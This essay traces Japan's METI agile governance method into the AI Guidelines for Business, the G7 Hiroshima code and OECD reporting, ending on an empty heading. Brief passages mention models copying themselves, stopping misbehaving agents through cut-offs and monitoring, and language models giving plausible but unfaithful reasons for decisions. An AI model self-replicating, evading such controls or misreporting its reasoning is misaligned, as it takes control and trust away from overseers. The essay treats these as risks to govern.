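# The legacy of METI's agile governance programme in Japanese AI policy

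## What METI meant by agile governance

Agile governance is a method of managing a technology's risks by repeating a cycle: analyse conditions and risks, set goals, design a system to meet them, put it into operation, and evaluate it. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) developed the method in three reports between 2020 and 2022, and over the same period applied it to artificial intelligence in voluntary guidelines for companies. The AI Guidelines for Business incorporated these guidelines in 2024. Japan passed the AI Promotion Act in 2025, and the government now plans to add penalties to it. Agile governance, as METI first described it, did not rule out binding law, although METI's guidelines on AI taken alone could easily give that impression.

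METI, Japan's industry ministry, was responsible in AI policy for promoting innovation and putting principles into business practice, according to NBR's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*. The principles were the seven Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which a government council adopted in March 2019: human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation. They are not binding, and they give companies little practical direction. An engineer cannot work out from a commitment to fairness which data to check, nor can a manager work out when to withhold approval. METI's expert report *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) says that members of one industry group had tried to turn AI principles into in-house rules and had concluded that they needed practical guidelines in between, which METI set out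 to supply.

### The cycle in the guidelines

METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022), version 1.1 of a text first published in July 2021, contain 21 action targets, 14 main and seven subordinate. They are meant for developers, which build or retrain AI systems; operators, which run a system for themselves or others and have some responsibility for its performance; and data providers, which supply training material. One company can be all three. The guidelines are not meant for people who only use a system. Each main target comes with short accounts by imaginary companies large and small, most of them in the first person, which readers may copy, adapt or ignore.

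The cycle starts with assessing conditions and risks. Top management should understand an AI system's possible benefits and harms, including unintended harms; how far the public accepts such systems; and whether the company has the people and experience to handle them. The company may decide at this stage to build nothing or to keep to low-risk uses. If it goes further, it considers setting AI governance goals, such as an AI policy. It can write its own or adopt the seven Social Principles unchanged.

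System design accounts for 11 of the 21 targets, and "system" here covers staff and internal rules as well as software. The company trains its people, agrees with its business partners on what information to share and who deals with which uncertainties, and prepares for accidents. The central task is gap analysis, in which the company compares its AI system with the goals it has set for it. Where there is a gap, the company works out what harm could follow and decides whether that harm is acceptable, given its severity, scope and frequency. If it is not, the company reconsiders how it builds or runs the system. People from outside the project should take part in the analysis. METI adds that it would be wrong to stop a project "simply because a gap was found", since the analysis is a starting point for improvement. An appendix lists 19 pages of questions to ask, from planning through to operation,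 but gives no threshold for acceptable harm. METI wants companies to reduce harm to a level that stakeholders accept, but leaves each company to decide when it has done so.

Implementation, in METI's sense, mostly means recording each gap analysis and how each system behaves in use, so that the company can explain itself to outsiders. The company should also consider publishing its AI governance practices alongside the other non-financial information that investors read. In the next step, evaluation, people independent of the management system check whether it works, and the company considers asking outsiders for their opinion. The company then returns to analysing conditions and risks.

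The method has two loops. In the inner loop, a company that misses its goals redesigns the system. In the outer loop, the company may have to revise the goals because circumstances have changed, which makes the method more than ordinary quality control. METI applied the same thinking to its own text, which it described as a living document that needs regular revision with outside participants.

The guidelines let a company skip four of their targets if it is prepared to explain why. It may skip assessing its own AI proficiency or setting governance goals if it judges the possible harm to be minor. After due consideration, it may also decide not to publish information on its AI governance or not to seek outside opinions, and METI does not restrict the reasons for these two decisions. This arrangement resembles "comply or explain", a rule that lets a company depart from a recommendation if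 it states its reasons. METI's version is mild because the company only has to be prepared to explain, and no authority checks the explanation. The guidelines also have no legal force, so a company can disregard the other 17 targets without explanation.

### Once round with a hiring tool

Suppose a retail chain buys a machine-learning tool that ranks job applicants. METI's guidelines contain no hiring example, but their accounts of imaginary companies can be combined into one. The chain is the operator, and the software firm that built the tool is the developer.

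The chain's staff begin by searching for past incidents. METI points them to a public database of more than 1,000 reports, where they find similar tools that marked down women. From opinion surveys, they conclude that people will accept a ranking by software only if the chain actively explains it. Using a readiness scale from the business federation Keidanren, they also find that the chain knows rather little about AI. The chain cannot justify going without goals by claiming that the potential harm is minor, because losing a job is not a minor harm. It adopts the seven Social Principles for the time being.

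It then appoints an AI governance officer and a review committee of people who have no part in the project. The committee takes its questions from METI's appendix, including whether there is enough data on each group of applicants and how the ranking changes when the developer alters one attribute at a time. When the developer changes only the applicant's sex, women rank lower, because the tool has learned old preferences from the chain's past hiring decisions. The appendix also includes a question about whether the developer has avoided data that could entrench discrimination, even if this makes the data less faithful to the real world. The committee finds the gap unacceptable, and the developer rebuilds the data set. The chain tells applicants that software ranks them, gives them somebody to contact and offers a review by a person instead.

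Once the tool is in use, the developer supplies automatic logs and teaches the chain's staff to read them. The staff mainly check whether current applicants still resemble the people the developer built the tool for. Internal auditors check that the committee does its work. The chain decides against consulting outside experts or the unions and records its reasons. A year later, it starts to recruit older, mid-career staff. The applicants no longer match the training data, and public opinion on such tools may also have changed, so the chain starts the process again.

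This is a sensible way to run a hiring tool, but the rejected applicant is only someone whom those in the chain think about. The guidelines give her no right to see the logs, contest the committee's finding or claim damages, so she would have to look to the law for any of these. METI itself warned companies that following the guidelines does not amount to complying with the law.

### A method that could include binding law

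Agile governance concerns how rules and systems change, and it can be mandatory or voluntary. A statute could require the chain to follow the same cycle, and an inspector could ask for the logs. Agile governance is therefore different from soft law, which means guidelines, codes and principles that a government issues or endorses without legal force. A ministry can leave a guideline unchanged for twenty years, while a parliament can order a review of a statute every two years. Agile governance also differs from self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules, because METI wanted users, engineers, academics and officials to take part as well. Nor is it deregulation, which removes duties, since METI's study group on governance proposed some new ones.

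That group produced the three "Governance Innovation" reports, on how to govern a society that closely joins digital and physical systems. The first, by METI (2020), opened by stating that laws and regulations would themselves need significant reform. Its summary, which METI (2021) reprinted in *Governance Innovation Ver. 2*, recommended a move from statutes that prescribe conduct to statutes that prescribe goals, with non-binding standards to help companies meet them. In the second report, the study group explained that the statute sets the minimum that every system within its scope must reach, and the company chooses how to reach it. The group called the company's side of this "comply and explain". This is stricter than "comply or explain" because the company has to meet the legal goal and also show how it did so.

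The study group suggested tough sanctions, including fines in proportion to turnover, changes to the rules for punishing a company alongside its staff, and certificates that a company would lose on conviction. It reasoned in a footnote that a penalty which could endanger the company gives it a reason to spend properly on prevention. The group also proposed leniency for companies that detect their own wrongdoing, report it, cooperate with investigators and prevent a repetition. It recommended considering deferred prosecution agreements, under which a prosecutor holds back a case while the company meets certain conditions, and rewards for whistleblowers in some fields.

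Its proposal on liability went further. The group argued that because AI systems behave statistically, some accidents will happen however careful the provider is, so courts should not base liability on fault. It favoured strict liability, under which the provider compensates the victim even if the provider was not at fault and the product was not defective. Victims would get relief quickly, and providers could calculate the cost and include it in their prices. For harms that nobody could have calculated in advance, the group thought a company that had properly accounted for its actions should not face immediate liability. It conceded that these harms would be hard to distinguish from calculable ones at first, and that companies might exploit this or capture their regulators.

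METI did prefer soft law, but alongside hard law rather than as a replacement for it. Its study group admitted that constantly changing goals and procedures are difficult to combine with statutes and judicial scrutiny. In a column in the same report, Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University and a member of the group, expected soft law to become the dominant instrument but insisted that statutes and courts would remain important.

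The third report, by METI (2022), includes an example of the method inside a binding statute. Under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, plants must in principle shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, a plant that uses technologies such as real-time monitoring and has an advanced risk management system may run for up to eight years without a shutdown. It must still carry out the inspections, but the way it does so changes with the technology. The study group later devoted a report to reforming regulations, sanctions and responsibilities together, as the law firm Atsumi & Sakai noted in *Our Policy Research Institute's recommendations were cited in the report* (2025).

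### The 2021 case against cross-sector rules

*AI Governance in Japan* explains why METI gave its AI guidelines no legal force. A separate METI expert group finished the report on 9 July 2021, the same month that *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* came out. The group considered whether Japan needed what it called horizontal regulation, binding rules for AI across all sectors.

1. Law struggles to keep pace with AI, and rules that prescribe conduct in detail can hold innovation back. It is better to govern by goals, and the Social Principles already supply them.
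2. Companies cannot easily get from those goals to daily practice, so they need an intermediate guideline.
3. If the authorities operated that guideline like a regulation, it could harm innovation in the same way. It should therefore not bind.
4. Benefit and harm depend on the use. Face recognition that unlocks a phone is one thing, and cameras that watch everyone in a city are another. Binding rules, where Japan needs them, should fix on particular uses, and in fields such as cars and health care the existing regulators should take the lead.
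5. Industry did not want binding rules for all AI, and the Consumer Affairs Agency was already improving consumers' understanding with a handbook.

The experts concluded in 2021 that "legally-binding horizontal requirements for AI systems is deemed unnecessary at the moment". Their closing remarks again limited this judgement to the time of writing, saying that governance should rest mainly on soft law "at least at this moment, except for some specific areas". They also said that a future debate on binding rules should weigh benefits as well as risks and allow for the chance that better technology would remove some of the risks.

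The argument's points about speed and detail are reasons to avoid prescriptive rules, but not a statute that sets binding goals, which METI's other study group was recommending. The point about uses is stronger, but a cross-sector law can itself sort uses by risk, and the European Commission had proposed such a law in April 2021.

The last support is the weakest, and the experts expressly rested their conclusion on it. Their evidence of industry opinion came largely from comments on the Commission's plans, and they found none that favoured binding rules for every application of AI. Companies could be expected to dislike such rules. As for consumers, the experts cited a European survey in which 43% felt that they received too little information about AI. They granted that a handbook could not solve this, because better literacy helps only if companies provide the information. They relied on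 the guideline to address this, so their case against binding rules depended on companies providing the information voluntarily.

Some companies worried that even voluntary guidelines would become a checklist they had to follow in practice. METI responded by making the examples optional and asking companies to use the guidelines alongside their own efforts.

METI's experts themselves raised the more serious objection, that companies may have too little incentive to use guidelines without legal force. They suggested that the government could publicise the guidelines' value to business or attach some benefit to using them, such as extra points in government purchases of AI systems for companies that respect AI principles. They also suggested surveys to find out whether companies used the guidelines, and left civil liability for further discussion.

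This reply is weak, because extra points in procurement give a firm that sells AI to ministries a reason to take part but give the retail chain none. METI's study group had already accepted that it is "not always enough" to persuade companies of their role and leave the rest to their own initiative. It therefore wanted sanctions and leniency to accompany the cycle, but the AI guidelines include the cycle without either.

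## How the METI guidelines became part of the AI Guidelines for Business

By 2023 the Japanese government had three sets of AI guidelines for companies. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), responsible for telecommunications, had written one on research and development in 2017 and one on the use of AI in 2019, and METI had written the third, on agile governance. Then generative AI spread, and on 26 May 2023 the AI Strategy Council, a panel of government advisers chaired by Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, published a summary of issues that called for a discussion of how to revise the existing guidelines. The council also wanted "guardrails" against the risks of AI, according to *On the AI Guidelines for Business (Version 1.0)* (Iino, 2024).

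METI and MIC responded by merging the three sets of guidelines. METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024) cites the spread of generative AI as the reason for the merger and a well-organised text for a broad range of companies as the aim. It includes no findings on how companies had used the earlier guidelines, although in 2021 METI's own experts had suggested surveys on this.

Each ministry consulted its own expert panel, and together they opened a draft to public comment from 20 January to 19 February 2024. They received 3,947 opinions, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024). MIC and METI's *Opinions on the "Draft AI Guidelines for Business" and Responses to Them* attributes 3,506 of these to individuals and the other 441 to 47 organisations. Commenters included Google, SoftBank, Keidanren and associations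 of record companies, magazine publishers, the anime industry and consumer advisers. The ministries published version 1.0 on 19 April 2024.

### What the ministries kept and what they changed

The new guidelines have a main text, on why companies should act and what they should do, and an appendix on how to do it. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0"* (2024) traces each part to its origin. The basic philosophy came from the Social Principles, and the ministries reworked it to fit foreign principles such as the OECD's. MIC's two sets of guidelines went into the common principles and the chapters for particular kinds of company. The main text's section on building AI governance took its structure from METI's guidelines, whose action targets moved to the appendix. In MIC's *(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2024), the governance material takes up about 50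 pages, more than any other part.

| | METI guidelines (2022) | AI Guidelines for Business (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | Organises the whole text | Organises one section of the main text and the matching part of the appendix |
| Action targets | 21, with imaginary companies as examples | In the appendix, with practical examples |
| Revision | Living document | Living document |
| Legal force | None | None |
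| Companies addressed | Developers, operators, data providers | Developers, providers, business users |
| Principles | The seven Social Principles or the company's own | Ten common principles |
| Aids to checking | 19 pages of questions for gap analysis | Checklists and worksheets for companies to adapt |
| Advanced AI | No separate part | Twelve items based on the G7's principles |

Most of the ten principles are old. The ministries split the earlier principle of fairness, accountability and transparency into three and added safety. The larger change is that each principle now comes with tasks. Under transparency, for example, a company should tell those affected that it uses AI, what it uses it for, how it collected the data and what the system cannot do. METI had left companies to work out most of this themselves, starting from whichever goals they chose.

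The ministries also changed the intended audience. METI's guidelines were not meant for companies that only use AI systems, but the new guidelines have a chapter for them. The new guidelines also no longer address data providers. According to the draft appendix, guidelines are very hard to apply to data sources that nobody manages, such as sensors or the general public, so the companies that receive the data have to take care of it.

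The part on advanced AI, meaning the most capable foundation models and generative systems, contains recommendations on matters that METI's 2022 guidelines barely addressed. Companies should look for misuse after release, share information about incidents with governments and competitors, and label AI-generated content where technically possible. Some items apply only to developers.

The guidelines remain voluntary. The ministries describe them as one reference among several for companies' own efforts, and do not expect anyone to carry out everything in the appendix.

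### The hiring tool again

The first example in the draft appendix is a hiring tool. A company trains a model on past application forms and its own decisions about them, and its recruiters use the output as reference when they screen new applicants. The company's development division counts as the developer, its systems and personnel development divisions as the provider, and the recruiters as the business user. The guidelines are not addressed to the applicants, who are "non-business users", a group that includes people harmed by AI they never operate.

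The retail chain in the earlier example, which bought its tool from a software firm, would now be a business user. The software firm would be the developer, and also the provider if it sells the tool as a working service. The draft makes the developer responsible for bias in training data and algorithms, the provider for bias in the system's configuration, and the business user for bias in whatever goes into the tool during use. The chain's committee found its problem in the training data, so the software firm is now clearly responsible for dealing with it. The chain should still tell applicants about the tool and consider having a person step in before the software alone produces an unfair result.

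In March 2025, version 1.1 of the AI Guidelines for Business made it desirable for companies to answer inquiries from people harmed by an AI evaluation or decision, as far as is necessary and reasonable, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. A rejected applicant can cite this provision when writing to the company, but cannot use it to force a reply.

### A living document on the record

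The ministries promised to keep revising the text in the spirit of agile governance, and they have done so. According to *Latest Developments in AI Governance Measures*, a METI presentation (Nagano, 2025), they revise it once or twice a year, with no fixed schedule. Version 1.01 appeared on 22 November 2024, version 1.1 on 28 March 2025 and version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Version 1.01 was numbered as a minor update, and MIC (2025) planned no interim update of that kind for the following fiscal year, leaving all changes to the end of that year.

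Version 1.1 dealt largely with newer kinds of generative AI. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune list additions on systems that handle images and sound as well as text, systems that look up documents before answering, and AI that writes code. The ministries divided risks into technical ones, such as attacks on a model or false output, and social ones, such as disinformation and energy use. They also asked companies to keep illegal content, including infringing copies, out of training data, and to check that the people who review an AI system's output are not biased.

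In version 1.2, the ministries defined AI agents as systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously towards a particular goal. They also defined "physical AI" as AI that acts on the material world through devices such as motors. A member of METI's panel had suggested leaving the definition and risks of agents to a later year, according to METI's *Summary of the Eighth Meeting of the Expert Group on AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). The ministries included agents anyway and postponed only "agentic AI", in which several agents work together. They advised companies to give an agent as few permissions as possible and to build in points where a person decides.

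The guidelines are a living document, and MIC and METI's *Fiscal 2025 Updates to the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) also includes corrections that have little to do with new products. The earlier text had recommended letting a model consult an outside database as a remedy for bias. The ministries deleted that advice because the database may be biased too. They warned developers that the grounds a language model gives for a decision are plausible reasons, not an account of how it reached the decision. They also moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones, since whether an output discriminates is partly a legal and moral judgement.

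The ministries grouped the changes in version 1.2 under seven headings and credited each to one or both of the expert panels. Companies appear as a source under only one heading, which covers policy news and examples of company practice. This probably understates their influence. In a survey and interviews in 2024–25, companies had complained that they could not tell which kind of actor they were, and version 1.2 clarified that a firm that fine-tunes a model and sells the resulting system is both developer and provider. Companies had also called the text long and abstract, and the ministries prepared a beginner's guide and a chatbot. According to METI's *Summary of the Ninth Meeting of the Expert Group on AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), one member of the ministry's panel said that staff in charge of AI products would still not know what to do after reading the guide.

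The next revision began on 30 October 2026 and is due in late March 2027. *Updated AI Guidelines for Business Due Next March* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) reports that officials told MIC's panel the advice on agents in version 1.2 was basic and poorly organised. They proposed setting out separately what developers, providers and business users should do. To limit an agent's permissions, the developer would restrict the data the model consults, the provider would restrict the tools it can use, and the business user would check regularly that it stays within bounds. To stop a misbehaving agent, the developer would build in a cut-off, the provider would monitor the service, and the business user would have a procedure ready. Robots would get emergency stop buttons and safety devices that work independently of the software. Officials also want to shorten the seven-page introduction and add examples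 from outside the technology industry.

The ministries revise the text mostly in response to new technology and partly in response to readers' complaints, but they leave out the step that METI called evaluation. When they explained version 1.2, they cited panel members' opinions, a company survey and research into governance trends, but no evidence on whether earlier advice had prevented any harm. In METI's terms, they repeat the outer loop each year without knowing the results of the inner loop.

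### How many companies use the guidelines

MIC has surveyed companies about the guidelines twice. In October 2024 it received 80 responses from 70 companies in three industry associations, and 61% of the responses came from IT and communications services. MIC's *Survey on the Uptake of the AI Guidelines for Business and the State of AI Governance* (2024) found that 79% of respondents knew the guidelines and 40% had used them in their work. Only 9% had used the checklists or worksheets, the successors to METI's questions for gap analysis. A year later MIC received 120 responses from 112 companies in five associations. Its *Summary of Results of the Company Survey on the AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) reported that 81% knew the guidelines and 46% had used them. The share that had circulated and used the guidelines throughout the company rose from 19% to 35%.

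These figures are weak evidence of growth. One of the two associations added in 2025 was the AI Governance Association, whose members are likely to be interested in AI governance. Even if the samples were random, a six-point rise between a sample of 80 responses and one of 120 could easily be due to chance.

The survey's figures for awareness and use are also too high to represent Japanese business as a whole. In March 2026 the panel member Jitsuzumi pointed out that the ministries had been sending the guidelines directly to the kind of companies surveyed. He argued that all of these companies should be using them, so a rate of 46% meant the work was only half done. An MIC official agreed that surveying IT associations had raised the awareness figure, according to MIC's *Summary of the Joint Meeting of the Conference toward AI Network Society and the AI Governance Study Group* (2026). In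 October 2026 MIC and METI began a wider survey covering 32 industry bodies and local governments.

Neither survey measures changes in conduct. MIC asked whether a department had ever used the guidelines, and for what. Common answers in 2025 were writing or updating internal rules, circulating the guidelines as a reference, and prioritising risks. One company reported that it reviews its checklist and governance arrangements each time the ministries revise the guidelines, as METI intended. But this is the company's own account, and a new internal rule does not show that anyone withdrew or rebuilt an AI system because of it.

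A smaller survey suggests that many companies would struggle even with the first step of the cycle. The AI Governance Association asked 115 of its members about their knowledge of AI in their own business, and 47 replied. Even among these members, about nine in ten did not know whether their outside partners and suppliers were using AI, the panel member Sakuma told the March meeting. Companies cannot analyse the risks of AI use that they do not know about.

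### Companies that would rather not

An obvious criticism of voluntary guidelines is that they reach only the companies willing to follow them. They may also burden those companies. In MIC's 2024 survey, one AI provider assumed that many companies attached little importance to the guidelines because they have no legal force, and it worried that following them would put it at a disadvantage. Another company said that applying them to small trial projects raised costs without helping the customer or itself.

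Defenders answer that companies face pressure from elsewhere, since a customer can write the guidelines into a contract. There are signs that this happens. Some companies told MIC that they consult the guidelines when they review contracts. In MIC's *Summary of the Company Survey and Interviews on the AI Guidelines for Business* (2025), a vendor complained that several customers had asked it to comply with the guidelines as though they were compulsory. But a member of METI's panel recalled discussing with companies how to use the guidelines when one firm orders AI work from another, without reaching a clear conclusion. Contracts also protect the parties to them, which do not include the rejected applicant.

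Reputation can be an effective incentive when an outsider checks what a company says about itself. In 2026 ASPIC, an association of Japanese cloud providers, set up a certificate for services that include generative AI. A third party confirms that the provider discloses details such as which model it uses and whether it trains on customers' data. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that ASPIC based the scheme on government policy, chiefly the guidelines. Applying is voluntary, so a company with nothing good to disclose can avoid the check.

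The argument from existing law is better, because that law applies whether or not a company volunteers. Kozuka, another member at the March 2026 meeting, reasoned that liability for an accident generally depends on negligence, which in turn depends on the steps the developer took. On this reasoning, a developer that followed socially accepted procedures should not be negligent, and the guidelines can set out those procedures. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, the chair of MIC's panel, agreed. The Civil Code does not define negligence, so courts judge it by general social standards, and Hirano expected the guidelines to become such a standard for AI developers.

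If courts take this view, a company could be held liable for ignoring guidelines it never agreed to. Hirano conceded, however, that there are few precedents because the field is so new. The argument also works only after somebody has been harmed, knows that AI was the cause and can afford to sue. It is strongest for car accidents, which Kozuka had in mind, and weakest for a job applicant who never learns why the chain rejected her. It also comes close to supporting the critics' point, since it relies on negligence law to hold an unwilling company liable and uses the guidelines as evidence. The law firm One Asia Lawyers, in *Global Business and Human Rights* (2026), warned clients not to conclude that they need do nothing because the AI Promotion Act contains no penalties.

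### A separate code for intellectual property

The government used a different kind of soft law for generative AI and intellectual property. In its 2026 Principle Code, it asks companies to disclose information and to either comply with the code or explain why they do not. METI's guidelines had applied this "comply or explain" approach only in a milder form and to a few of their targets.

Since version 1.1, the AI Guidelines for Business have described it as desirable for companies to respond to rights holders who ask about training data. Developers do not have to explain a failure to respond. The comply-or-explain code requires companies that accept it to either comply or give their reasons, which rights holders can then dispute. But companies can ignore the code altogether, and nobody has the power to reject a poor explanation.

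In March 2026, while the code was still under debate, a member of METI's panel advised against working the code's contents into the AI Guidelines for Business. The member wanted the ministries to first treat the guidelines as an independent document, then decide what the code required of them. A company that trains a generative model would then have two voluntary texts on overlapping subjects, with a duty to explain itself under only one.

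## Japan's position in the Hiroshima AI Process

The twelve items on advanced AI in the AI Guidelines for Business came from the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large democracies in which the European Union also takes part. Japan held the presidency in 2023, when the members were taking different approaches to AI. Japan kept to guidelines, while the EU was negotiating a binding law. The United States obtained voluntary commitments from large developers in July and in October ordered some of them to report to the government.

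### Common standards, different laws

Japan wanted interoperability, meaning that different national systems can recognise common standards, and did not ask the other members to copy its guidelines. Harmonisation is more ambitious because it makes the rules themselves the same. If the Japanese and EU systems are interoperable, a developer that sells one model in Tokyo and Paris can test it once and use the results both to follow Japan's voluntary guidelines and to show that it complies with EU law. Under harmonised rules, the developer would have the same duties in both cities, with the same legal force.

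Interoperability suited Japan because its leverage was limited. According to *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Japan recognised that it could neither set standards through market power, as the United States can, nor lead global standardisation, as the EU can. It therefore left American and European rules alone and sought agreement on core principles. Japan was also fairly neutral between the United States and the EU, and was the only Asian G7 member. CSIS adds that Japan's AI strategy has been more concerned with interoperability than with reducing risks at home. The evidence for this is thin, mainly that strategy documents list "international contribution" first under AI risk.

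In a commentary for NBR, Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University describes Japan's longer-term aim as "incremental convergence", a gradual alignment through shared principles and mutual learning. If that works, national rules will grow more alike, though no government has to change its laws to take part.

### From Takasaki to the policy framework

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023. Three Japanese ministers, including those of METI and MIC, chaired the meeting. The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) stressed interoperability between AI governance frameworks and accepted that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". In a modest action plan annexed to the declaration, the G7 ministers resolved to encourage the use of international technical standards and to seek a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. They also planned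 talks on generative AI, which the G7 leaders turned into the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May.

In October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed two documents for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. One contains eleven guiding principles, and the other is a voluntary code of conduct with more detailed advice on each.

The comprehensive policy framework followed in December. It combined the principles and the code with an OECD report on generative AI and joint projects, such as research on countering disinformation. The G7 also extended the principles to everyone involved with AI, including users, and added a twelfth principle on responsible use, which covers digital literacy and help in detecting weaknesses. Habuka and Socol de la Osa call the framework the first AI policy package that G7 leaders had agreed on, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

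Japan then looked for support outside the G7. In May 2024 it launched a Friends Group of 49 countries and regions, which had grown to 58 by October 2025. Members endorse the spirit of the process but take on no legal duties, which helps explain why so many could join.

### What developers should do under the code

Under the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, developers should test their systems at several stages, especially before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers should consider whether the system could help somebody build a chemical or biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or interfere with critical infrastructure. They should also consider the risks of discrimination, disinformation and models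 copying themselves.

After release, the developer should correct faults, perhaps paying outsiders to find them. It should publish a report on each significant new release, with test results, limitations and suitable uses. It should protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by insiders and hackers. The advice on misuse, incidents and labelling AI-generated content is the same as in the Japanese guidelines. Other actions are to publish a risk management policy, fund safety research, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

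The Hiroshima code of conduct is more specific than METI's guidelines but still contains few thresholds. For example, developers should not release systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but they have to decide for themselves which risks are substantial.

The code sets no penalty for developers that ignore it and gives no authority the power to demand their test results. The G7 promised in it only to develop proposals for monitoring, and asked organisations to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 therefore presented the code as interim guidance and left its members free to legislate. METI's experts had similarly limited their case against cross-sector rules in 2021.

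### How much came from METI

The clearest trace of METI's programme is in the Takasaki declaration, in which ministers acknowledged the need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance and legal frameworks". They wanted to base a possible common approach on the work of the Taskforce on Governance for a Digitalized Society, a voluntary group with members from across the G7. The taskforce had written governance principles for "a Society based on Cyber Physical Systems", and stakeholders had discussed agile governance with the ministers on the basis of those principles two days before the declaration. METI's 2021 governance report had included a chapter on the same kind of society.

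METI's minister was one of the chairs, so the idea very likely came from his ministry, although the declaration credits only the taskforce. The ministers also wrote of "legal frameworks", so agile governance still included law, as it had for METI's study group.

However, this passage concerns emerging technologies in general. The word "agile" does not appear in the declaration's passages on AI or anywhere in the code. What the code shares with METI's programme is a set of more common ideas:

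- **Revision.** The G7 called the code a "living document", to be updated in consultation with outsiders. METI had used the same phrase for its guidelines, but the phrase is too common to show where the G7 got it.
- **Risk.** At Takasaki, ministers wanted AI rules to be "risk-based and forward-looking", and the code also recommends a risk-based approach. METI had favoured this, but so had the European Commission in its 2021 proposal.
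- **National discretion.** The code includes the sentence "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches". This matches Japan's aim of interoperability, but any member that wanted to keep its own rules had reason to support it.

Other sources of the Hiroshima code of conduct are better documented. The G7 described the code as building on the OECD's 2019 AI principles. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by the American developer Inflection AI, also traces it to the commitments the White House obtained in July 2023.

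The OECD principles have a Japanese source. At Takasaki, ministers recalled that a G7 discussion in 2016 had helped lead to the principles. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister in charge of MIC, had opened that discussion by proposing eight principles for AI research. Japan's best-documented contribution to the code's content therefore came from MIC, four years before METI published its first report on agile governance.

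### Companies report on themselves

The G7's promised monitoring took the form of a questionnaire. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), G7 ministers agreed in Trento in March 2024 to monitor voluntary use of the code. They gave the task to the OECD, which opened its reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing them, informing the public about AI systems, internal governance, labelling AI content, safety research, and benefits to society. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers in full without checking them.

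The OECD's public list contained 60 reports from 44 organisations at the end of November 2026. Eleven of the organisations were Japanese and had submitted 17 of the reports.

| Reports published | 2025 | 2026, to end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other countries | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and its organisations went from submitting no reports to submitting more than any other country's. This suggests that encouragement from the host government increases reporting. Such encouragement may partly explain Japan's strong showing in the first year.

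Keeping companies involved is harder. The OECD invites them to update their reports annually, but nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not submitted an update by the end of November 2026. They include SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Abeja, although Abeja's first report was only a year old. All three were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged in May to use a new version of the questionnaire, according to the OECD (2026). Six months later, fewer than half of those that pledged had published a report.

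The new version has separate routes for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy them, and it covers AI agents. Several questions now combine boxes to tick with space for an explanation. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a first look at 31 of the 2026 reports, says this makes practices easier to compare. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next full review, but will now include those it receives by 15 January 2027.

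So far, the questionnaire has changed more than the code. In November 2026 the OECD was still referring companies to the G7's October 2023 text, while Japan's ministries had kept revising their guidelines.

### What the reports are worth

The OECD (2025) concluded from the first 20 reports that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, but it based this conclusion on the organisations' own accounts.

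Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, were more critical. They read 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and often did not distinguish what they already did from what they planned. Telecommunications and IT services firms, which include NTT, KDDI and Fujitsu, described thorough committees and legal reviews but wrote little about the dangers specific to advanced AI. The questionnaire was partly at fault, because it often asked whether a company did something and not how.

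The new version leaves a larger gap. *Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that companies do not have to disclose which AI risks they face or which measure addresses each risk. A developer can report that it uses red-teaming without naming any harm its testers looked for. An unchecked report of this kind is weak evidence that a system is safe.

Defenders can reply that the reports make practices comparable. A business customer can compare two suppliers' answers, notice that one has no procedure for incidents, and ask why. Researchers can see whether a company's answers change from year to year. Some benefits come before publication, because departments have to agree on who is responsible for what and may discover gaps, much as they would in METI's gap analysis.

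Two companies can tick the same box in their Hiroshima Process reports for very different work, so readers are comparing companies' claims about what they do. Outside checks would help, and Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose whether anyone has independently audited their answers. Bogen and colleagues also found that companies may resist closer comparison if it exposes their weaknesses. When researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese, they met objections to their proposal to rank or score the reports.

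The framework has done more for interoperability, at least on paper. In June 2026 the French centre CeSIA compared the new questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concerned matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of these aligned strongly or partly with EU requirements. A company can therefore reuse evidence it prepared for the EU. Reporting helps a Japanese developer less with EU compliance. It saves some paperwork, but the OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so the developer still has to satisfy the European authorities separately.

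### How the principles returned to Japan

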